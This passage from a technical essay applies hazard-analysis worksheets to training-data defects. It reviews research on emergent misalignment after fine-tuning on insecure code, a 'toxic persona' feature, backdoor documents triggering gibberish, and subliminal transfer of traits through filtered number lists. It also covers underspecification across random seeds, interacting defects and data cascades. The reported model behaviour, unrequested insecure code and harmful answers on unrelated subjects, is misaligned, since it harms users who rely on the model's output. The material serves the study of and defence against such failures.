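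Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python text, 22.3% of answers were misaligned at 20% insecure code, and 25.0% at 90%. Some misalignment remained when only 5% of the examples were insecure code.

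Harm in the coding format grew on average with the share of bad code, as the proportion premise requires, but very little between 20% and 90%. On some questions it fell as the share rose, and chance is an unlikely explanation because there were six training runs at each of three shares. The clean conversations mainly taught the model when not to show the behaviour, so the standard test stopped detecting it.

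Wang and colleagues also compared obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor, with subtly wrong advice, and found that the subtle advice led to slightly more misalignment. A team that ranked defects by how bad they looked would have put these two in the wrong order, as the carmaker's team did with its random labelling errors and marked crossings.

### Characters and implied intent

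Betley's team suggested that the model picks up the intent behind the answers. Wang and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training and fine-tuning strengthens the ones that would give such answers. A small calculation shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose a model can answer either as a careful assistant or as a malicious one, and starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the careful one. Asked for ordinary code, the malicious character leaves a security hole half the time and the careful one 5% of the time. Each insecure answer in the training data then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by ten:

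odds of malicious after n examples = (1/999) · (0.50/0.05)ⁿ

After three examples the two characters are about equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 1,000 times as likely as the other. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would supply it about equally often, so the ratio in the bracket is 1 and more examples don't change the odds.

The calculation reproduces the original control, but it exaggerates the effect. It predicts that the model would be malicious all the time after 6,000 examples, and GPT-4o was not. One reason might be that other characters fit the data too. A careless programmer with no ill will could leave security holes as often as a malicious one. In that case, the code wouldn't change their relative odds, which would still depend on earlier training, so the same 6,000 examples could make one model malicious and another careless.

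Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original model, it gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the bad answers became rarer. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, though several other features, many related to sarcasm, also influenced the answers. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

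Costa and Vicente think fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for a good part of that increase, and the damage could accompany the misalignment without causing it.

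Part of the outcome may be predictable before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question at that stage could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. That could help a team fill in the consequence column, but they would need the model as well as the dataset.

### Replications and reversals

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three other models became misaligned with one seed. Larger models were generally more affected.

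Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. It was only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture. These results may not conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which depended on models with more than 200 billion weights, since the largest model here had 70 billion.

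The choice of questions also affects the result. Averaged over Domingues's eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The exact figures are uncertain, because each combination was trained only once and other language models did the scoring. Still, "becomes misaligned" is too vague for a worksheet if two models with the same score can be dangerous in different ways.

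Emergent misalignment is often easy to reduce. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the coding task. Stopping early did not work for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned. Medical advice is closer in subject to questions about harm and safety, so some of that misalignment was not far from the subject of the training data.

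Wang and colleagues reversed the effect in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, so training on one subject could also repair damage from another. Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the effect could remain after a much longer repair. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions, but in the coding format about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. Even at that low rate, an assistant with millions of users would produce many misaligned answers.

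### Preferences passed on through numbers

A reviewer can spot insecure code, but would find nothing bad in the data used in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data on an unrelated subject, such as lists of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often acquires the trait. Cloud's team reported this for misalignment as well as for favourite animals.

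van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on smaller models. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered answers, and a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. For elephants, dogs and tigers, however, the Qwen students named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect for any trait.

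A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from ordinary ones (AUC 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing). In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find a signal in other models. It lay in how often the teacher used each number, although any single number is acceptable on its own. Sequences that copied only these frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

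Cloud's team explained the effect by the common origin of teacher and student. Suppose both start from the same weights w₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those weights. Let J describe how the outputs on the number task respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

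step = η · Jᵀ · (J·d)

and the agreement between that step and the teacher's change is

d · step = η · |J·d|² ≥ 0

So the student moves towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, neither towards nor away from them. The subject of the training data affects only J, while d can include the preference for owls. The argument applies to small changes and doesn't determine how strongly the trait will show up. If the student started from different weights, J would differ between the two models and the guarantee would no longer hold.

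Cloud's team found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a shared origin might be necessary. Tang and colleagues show that transfer can happen without a shared origin, although having one helps a great deal. In the table, which covers Pythia models, a run counts as a clear transfer if the student preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

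| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The largest gain in the bottom row was 61.1 points, so strong transfer is rare but possible when the origin differs. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo.

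Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can strengthen a related but different trait in the student.

### Guidewords for these defects

A HAZOP team could have found most of these defects with ordinary guidewords if it had chosen the right parameter, but it would probably have listed only some of their consequences.

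| Defect | Guideword and parameter | Consequence a team might write | Measured consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 backdoor documents | "As well as", documents | Very slightly worse text | Gibberish after one phrase, normal text otherwise |
| Insecure code nobody asked for | "Other than", match between request and answer | Model writes insecure code | Insecure code and, in some models, harmful answers on other subjects |
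| Insecure code requested for teaching | None, if the team intended to include it | None | Insecure code and, in GPT-4.1, some harmful answers to prompts about teaching |
| Numbers from a model with an unwanted trait | "Other than", source of the data | None, since the numbers are valid | The trait, mainly in students that share the teacher's origin |

The parameter matters most for the code, because a team that applied "other than" only to the quality of the answers would have treated the teaching dataset and the original one as equally defective. For the numbers, a team that examined only their content would have found no deviation. It would also have needed to record which model produced the numbers and which model would train on them.

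A team working today could better describe the consequences of the code and the numbers, because it could look them up. But the effects vary between models, and insecure code consistently misaligned only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models. The team could reasonably write "may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects" and plan a test. It could not say how likely this was without training the model in question.

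These experiments contradict the strict version of locality, in which bad code causes only bad code. They fit a weaker version better, in which the harm often follows superficial cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The harm had spread from food to money, but it appeared when the question had a cue related to the sea. The carmaker's detector is less likely to fail in such unexpected ways, since it can answer only "pedestrian" or "background". For a model that answers any question, a team should also ask about unrelated subjects in the format and vocabulary of the suspect data. The team would still have to guess which features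 of the data act as cues, and few people who found poisoned fish recipes would think to test questions about maritime business.

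## The same data, different models: underspecification

The carmaker's worksheet has no column for the type of model or the random seed. Omitting them makes sense only if the data determine the outcome regardless of other training choices, which is the determination premise. Some earlier results count against this premise. The Waterbirds networks' performance on their worst group depended heavily on how long they were trained, and training on insecure code misaligned three open language models with one seed but not with another.

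The Waterbirds networks at least had different average scores, so a developer had some reason to choose the better one. The problem is worse if two models get the same test score but behave differently in deployment.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models from the same training data and model type that do equally well on held-out test data. Unlike overfitting, which shows up as worse performance on held-out data than on training data, underspecification goes undetected in the ordinary held-out test because all the models do equally well on it.

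Distribution shift, a difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use, can reveal underspecification but is not the same thing. If every retrained detector fails the same way in fog, there is a shift but little sign of underspecification.

Shortcut learning overlaps more with underspecification. When the crossing stripes matched the label in 95% of images, the best-scoring rule relied on them, so any well-trained detector would have too. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin-lesion network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Underspecification arises when the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well, so some training runs may produce a model that uses the shortcut and others one that does not.

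### Two weights and one equation

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is always x₁, but x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every training example. In the carmaker's case, x₁ might measure the outline of a person and x₂ the stripes of a crossing.

Since the two inputs are equal, the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)·x₁, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. With weights (1, 0) the model uses only the person, and with (0, 1) it uses only the stripes. Both make perfect predictions on the training data and on held-out data from the same collection, where x₂ also equals x₁.

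Training has to end at one of these solutions. With squared error, the loss on an example and its response to each weight are

ℓ = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² · x₁²

∂ℓ/∂w₁ = ∂ℓ/∂w₂ = 2 · (w₁ + w₂ − 1) · x₁²

Every training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. The pair moves only along the direction (1, 1), and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its starting value, d. Training ends at

w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

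Suppose that x₂ no longer matches x₁ when the model is in use, and the model receives the input (1, −1), which represents a person with no stripes nearby. The correct answer is 1, and the model predicts w₁ − w₂, which is d.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Held-out error | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
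| −0.4 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

The random numbers at the start of training determine the prediction, and the training data have no influence on it. Adding a million more examples with x₂ = x₁ would not change that.

A single training example at (1, −1) would determine both weights, because it adds the equation w₁ − w₂ = 1 to w₁ + w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. However, the model may learn from such examples very slowly. If they make up one in 1,000 and all inputs are 1 or −1, training corrects the difference between the weights about 1,000 times more slowly than their sum. Developers who end training once the average error is low could do so long before the difference has changed much.

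Developers can also remove the influence of the seed without adding data. A small penalty on large weights pulls both weights to about 0.5, wherever they start. The model then always predicts zero at (1, −1), which is consistent but still wrong. A penalty on w₂ alone would lead to the correct weights, (1, 0), but the developers would have to know that x₂ was the input to distrust.

D'Amour and colleagues show the same problem in a standard model of epidemics. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between β and 1/D, not the value of each. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, D could be 1 and β 1.1, or D could be 20 and β 0.15. The share of the population infected at the peak is about 0.4% in the first case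 and about 30% in the second. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

### Fifty networks with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in large models by training the same model several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirming that the resulting versions had nearly equal held-out scores. They then compared the versions on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. If the versions differed on a stress test by more than chance would explain, the training procedure was underspecified in that respect.

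The image recognition experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on ImageNet. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, fine-tuned from a single pretrained model. The BiT copies varied in their seed and in how the new weights' starting values were set. The stress tests were ImageNet's test images with heavy artificial corruption, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

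| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images didn't help identify which copy would do best on corrupted images, because their correlation with the scores on each type of corruption was weak and could have been zero.

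Still, pixelation lowered the copies' accuracy by 56 points on average, and changing the seed moved the result by only a few points either way. A worksheet row that read "much less accurate on pixelated images" would have been right for practically every copy. The determination premise fails here in its strict form, but the direction of the effect stays the same after retraining, and that is what a team needs for planning.

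Averages can hide larger differences, though. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Some of this disagreement is expected, because networks that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways. But BiT was right about half the time on ObjectNet, and its copies still disagreed on 25% of the images.

The medical results are less clear-cut because the test sets were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more among the copies on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the ordinary test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and small test sets produce more variation by chance. After allowing for that, the difference was still unlikely to be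 due to chance (p = 0.007).

They also compared ten copies of a network for skin conditions across four skin types. The variation between copies was larger than chance would readily explain for only one skin type, a group of 798 images (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and they describe it as exploratory.

For language, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times. On a task that asks which noun a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The correlation between a model's choices and the actual share of women in different occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted it. Models from the same original training run tended to have similar correlations. So when a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the result depends partly on a random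 seed the company did not choose.

Another network used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three designs. To check whether the networks relied on hospital routine instead of the patient's condition, they shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and became more spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly at different points in different patients' records.

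Changing a model's inputs can expose the same problem as changing the seed. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that they are near-duplicates, like x₁ and x₂, so researchers usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on a group with other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

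### When the ordinary score is a good guide

Scores on ordinary tests also vary with the seed, but training many copies and keeping the best may barely improve the model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage had been luck.

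Fully trained copies are therefore about equally good on ordinary data. Jordan found that this no longer held when the test data came from a different source than the training data, or when training was unstable. His result also means that a small stress test can make equally good models look different.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence against a large role for underspecification. It compares the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models, from simple classical methods to large networks, on ordinary test data and on data from another source. In many cases, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when their two accuracies were plotted against each other on rescaled axes. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

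| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in the same way | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 (pretrained), 0.536 (not pretrained) | 66 and 63 |

If the ordinary score predicts the score elsewhere this well, models with the same ordinary score will score about the same elsewhere. The carmaker could choose the detector with the best test score and expect it to be among the best in a similar city. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the first three in the table, models trained only on the original data will fall within about one point of the line.

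The fit is a little less impressive than it looks because the models range from poor to very good. Across such a wide range, R² can be near 1 even if models with the same test score differ by a point or so on new data. The fit also describes average accuracy over a whole dataset, so two detectors could be equally accurate in a new city while one of them misses most of the people away from crossings.

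Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, networks must decide whether a small piece of tissue contains a tumour. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on a new one. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each type of network over ten runs, so network design also contributed to it.

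Models that score higher on familiar data sometimes do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten Camelyon17 networks with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes. For almost every network, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar ones rose. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

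They call this misspecification, because aiming for the best ordinary score leads away from the model that works best in use. It is close to D'Amour's structural failure. Misspecification and underspecification can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes, the trade-off disappeared. These models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy on the new hospital, which looks like pure underspecification.

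Teney and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because they kept only models with high ordinary scores, but they admit it is hard to estimate how common the trade-offs are. Label noise may be one cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that enough wrong labels can turn the relationship from positive to negative on coloured digits and satellite images. On the satellite images, it stayed positive if training stopped before the network fitted the wrong labels.

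Ordinary accuracy therefore seems to be a good guide to performance on new data when they resemble the old, as with a test set collected by the same method, but an unreliable one when they come from a new hospital's equipment. The carmaker has no sure way to tell in advance whether accuracy will be a good guide for a new city or a new camera.

### Language models trained several times over

Training a large language model even twice is expensive, so most multi-seed studies use small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same text and differed only in the seed.

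Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable, but the answers were less so. Agreement between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models of the same size could therefore have nearly the same score but answer many questions differently.

Two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, were clear outliers. The loss jumped suddenly during training in both runs and in no others, so developers could have spotted the problem without a stress test. Gender bias scores varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues think poor bias tests explain this better than real differences in bias do. This is also a reason to be cautious about some of the BERT results.

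*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds differed in their next-token probabilities. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did, so size seems to reduce this variation. Agreement was less reliable for rare tokens than for common ones. If the same is true of rare situations, models trained with different seeds would differ most where the training data are thinnest, which is also where a safety team has the fewest test examples.

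A larger model can still vary a great deal between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six seeds to fine-tune a speech recognition model, with a decoder of about 2 billion weights, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. The share of words the model got wrong differed between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice.

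All six runs began from identical weights, so starting values can't explain the result, although they did in the two-weight example. The seed could affect training only through the order of the recordings and through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left most of the variation in place. The order of the recordings is the most likely remaining cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers.

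The seed also affected some groups of speakers more than others. On a second set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers, for whom the model performed worst, differed by 4.68 points between seeds. A developer who trained the model once could not have known whether the gap between groups came from the recordings or from that training run.

### A gap in the data or in the procedure

A HAZOP team could record underspecification as a data defect, under the guide word "part of". In the two-weight example, the missing part is any case in which x₁ and x₂ differ, and adding one such case would make the correct weights the only perfect fit. D'Amour and colleagues similarly attribute underspecified failures to a lack of information in the training data. The speech experiment gives this view some support. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged the training set to 960 hours with more varied recordings,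 the seed mattered less. Adding more recordings of the same clear kind did not help, and variation between seeds was greater at 460 hours than at 100.

One argument for calling underspecification a property of the whole training procedure is that developers can remove it without changing the data. In the kidney study, a network that was never given the time of day could not rely on it, yet did as well as the others on the ordinary test. In the two-weight example, a penalty on w₂ also removes the underspecification. Whether the data are sufficient also depends on the model. Even if stripes and people always occur together in a dataset, a detector that cannot register stripes cannot learn to rely on them, so the data leave nothing undecided for it.

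The data view also faces a practical objection. If k features always occur together, the training data determine only one combination of their weights and leave k − 1 undecided. The team would need at least k − 1 kinds of example that separate the features, and would have to know what the features are before training. A detector with more weights than training images always has undecided combinations. Many of them will never matter on the road, but the team can't list the ones that will. Counting every separating case as part of the intent would again only make the coverage premise true by definition.

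On balance, underspecification belongs to the procedure, and the data are one part of that procedure. A missing case is still worth recording as a data defect whenever the team can name it. For the carmaker, the two views lead to different rows:

| | As a data defect | As a property of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Images, "part of": no pedestrians away from crossings and no empty crossings | Training objective, "part of": nothing favours people over stripes |
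| Consequence | Detector may rely on stripes and miss people away from crossings | Some training runs produce a detector that relies on stripes, and others don't |
| Safeguard | Collect the missing images | Add a constraint, and stress-test every trained detector |
| When the row is closed | When the images are in the dataset | Never for good, since each new training run reopens it |

If the missing images are the whole problem, the carmaker can fix the dataset once and reuse it. But if the training procedure is underspecified, a test result applies only to the detector tested, so the carmaker needs to test again each time it retrains, even on the same data.

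Voting among several detectors, which worked well against label noise, is less reliable here. In the two-weight example, if the difference between the starting weights averages zero across the copies, their average prediction at (1, −1) is zero, while the right answer is 1. D'Amour and colleagues likewise note that averaging doesn't necessarily beat a careful choice of one model. Disagreement between the copies is still useful, because it can show that an input is unlike the training data.

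Underspecification also makes the other premises harder to test. Suppose a defect makes one training run in five dangerous. A team that injects the defect and retrains n times will see no dangerous model with probability

(1 − 0.2)ⁿ

That is 80% for a single run and 33% for five. The team would need 14 runs to bring it below 5%.

Measurements of average harm have a similar problem. If repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of σ, two single runs will differ by more than 2.77σ about one time in 20 from the seed alone. Ginjala and colleagues apply this rule to the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, measured as a fraction of the overall error rate. With 460 hours of training data, the gaps in two systems trained once each had to differ by more than 0.30 before the seed alone was unlikely to explain the difference. They estimated σ from only six runs,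 so the threshold is rough. A carmaker that removed its night images, retrained once and counted the extra missed pedestrians would have no threshold at all, and could easily mistake the effect of a new seed for the effect of the missing images.

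## Many causes, many effects, and whether a hazard can be traced back

Suppose the carmaker does enough training runs to average out the effect of the random seed, injecting one defect at a time and counting how many more pedestrians the detector misses. Real datasets contain several defects at once, so these counts are a good guide to their combined effect only if the separability premise holds and the effects add up. Investigators also need the premise when they work backward from a missed pedestrian to the worksheet row that explains it.

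### Five kinds of tangle

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-many | One defect causes several hazards | Stripes in nearly every pedestrian image lead to missed people at kerbs and false alarms at empty crossings |
| Many-to-one | Several defects cause the same hazard | Too few night images and lost pedestrian labels both lead to missed people in the dark |
| Interaction | The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | Few night images and badly drawn boxes together cause far more misses than expected |
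| Masking | One defect hides the effect of another | Most night labels are wrong, but the detector sees too few night images to learn the error |
| Overdetermination | Either of two defects is enough on its own | Two labelling contractors both mark wheelchair users as background |

Burton's table of errors and causes contains both one-to-many and many-to-one relations, which the team can handle by adding rows to the worksheet. The team can still add up the rows to predict the total harm, but it can't infer the cause from the hazard.

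Interaction is more serious, and masking and overdetermination are special cases of it. When a defect is masked, an attempted repair can even cause new harm. In the example, the detector recognises most people in the dark because it learned what people look like from correctly labelled day images. If the team collects more night images and sends them to the same annotators, the detector will learn the annotators' mistake and miss more people than before.

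### Two mild defects and fifteen per cent missed

The figures in this example are invented. Annotators draw a box around each person, and the carmaker crops its training images to the boxes. A loose box includes a wide margin of background. The table gives the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, averaged over many training runs.

| | Tight boxes | Loose boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough night images | 2% | 3% |
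| Few night images | 4% | 15% |

The shortage of night images adds two points and the loose boxes add one, so a team that adds the effects will predict 5% for both defects together. The true figure is 15%. The interaction is the part that the separate effects leave unexplained:

15 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 10 points

Multiplying the separate effects doesn't account for the joint effect much better. Having few night images doubles the misses and loose boxes raise them by half, which gives a miss rate of 6%. One plausible reason for the large joint effect is that a person in dark clothes hardly stands out from the dark margin inside a loose box, so the detector needs many night examples to learn which part of the box matters. A few are enough when the boxes are tight.

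A team that tested each defect separately would see 4% and 3%, and might accept both. It would also have trouble working out how much each defect contributed. The two defects together add 13 points. Collecting more night images removes 12 of them if the boxes stay loose, and tightening the boxes removes 11 if night images stay scarce, which adds up to 23. A common convention averages over both orders of repair, assigning 7 points to the night images and 6 to the boxes. These add up to 13, but neither figure is what the team would gain from any repair.

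Overdetermination creates the opposite difficulty, because each defect can look harmless when another is enough to cause the same failure. Suppose 400 training images show wheelchair users. The labels of 100 are correct, and two contractors have each marked 150 others as background, so 75% of the labels are wrong. If the team removes one contractor's images, 150 of the remaining 250 labels, or 60%, are still wrong. A detector that follows the majority still misses wheelchair users, so a team that tested each contractor's images this way would wrongly conclude that neither set caused the failure. Removing both sets solves the problem. The team would learn more from the detector's confidence than from its decisions, because removing one contractor's images lowers the probability of "background" from 75% to 60%.

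Interactions can also make the joint harm smaller than the sum of the separate harms, as seemed to happen with the combined faults in Chan's experiments. A team therefore can't correct for interactions by adding a fixed safety margin.

### AND gates and OR gates

Safety engineers already have a tool for combinations of causes. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works down to its causes through logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to be present. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q, the probability of the event above the gate is

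OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

AND: p · q

A plant's drawing usually shows which gate to use. If two pumps run in parallel and either can supply the whole flow, the flow stops only when both fail, so the gate is AND. The carmaker has no such drawing of its detector. Even if the team has the full table of misses, its choice of gate depends on where it sets its limit.

| Unacceptable miss rate | Conditions that exceed it | Gate |
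|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5% | Either defect, or both | OR |
| Above 3.5% | Few night images, whatever the boxes | None, since loose boxes drop out of the tree |
| Above 10% | Both defects together | AND |

In a fault tree, each defect is either present or absent, so the tree also can't show whether a shortage of night images is slight or severe. If the tree has only AND and OR gates, an extra defect can never make the hazard less likely.

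In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) recommend fault trees, HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for datasets. They note that a fault tree needs a hazard that somebody has already defined. FMEA works upwards from the failure of individual components and may miss interactions between failures. STPA looks for unsafe control actions in the whole system and captures interactions, but it produces so many scenarios that engineers struggle to rank them.

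The Bayesian network that Qi and colleagues sketched could represent any pattern of interaction, but it would need a probability for every combination of causes. Ten possible defects have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

### From 210 deviations to 21,945 pairs

A worksheet with seven guidewords, six parameters and five stages of data preparation has

7 × 6 × 5 = 210 deviations

210 × 209 / 2 = 21,945 pairs of deviations

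There are also about 1.5 million groups of three. Some cells will be empty because the guideword makes no sense there, but the total remains large. Discussing each pair for ten minutes would take the team over 3,600 hours, or about two years of full working days.

To test every pair of defects, the team would need one clean dataset, 210 with a single defect and 21,945 with two. Training five times on each dataset would take 110,780 runs. If each run takes one machine a day, the tests would take about 300 years of machine time.

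Most pairs of defects probably don't interact much, so a sensible team would not test them all. It would start with defects that affect the same images, such as scarce night images and loose boxes around people at night. The team could also put a random half of the defects into each training run and use statistics to separate their effects. A few hundred runs might give rough estimates of each defect's individual effect. Finding the important pairs would take many more runs, unless only a few pairs matter.

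### Data cascades

Most of the evidence from working projects is people's recollections. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who develop AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

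The researchers looked for data cascades, chains of events in which a data problem leads to compounding harm later in a project. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners who reported it | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable physical surroundings | 54.7% | Poor performance in use |
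| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Poor performance; late consultation of experts |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Poor performance; damaged relations with partners |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Manual checks, mostly by chance |

Poor performance appears in three of the four rows, so it doesn't identify the source. Practitioners had no clear indicators of the state of the data and relied on measures such as accuracy, which describe the whole system.

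The delay between cause and effect makes tracing even harder. Cascades from changes in the physical surroundings took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was deployed. For instance, wind or rain could shift a traffic camera slightly, and the model would then fail to detect violations. By the time someone notices the failure, the staff, the equipment and the data may all have changed.

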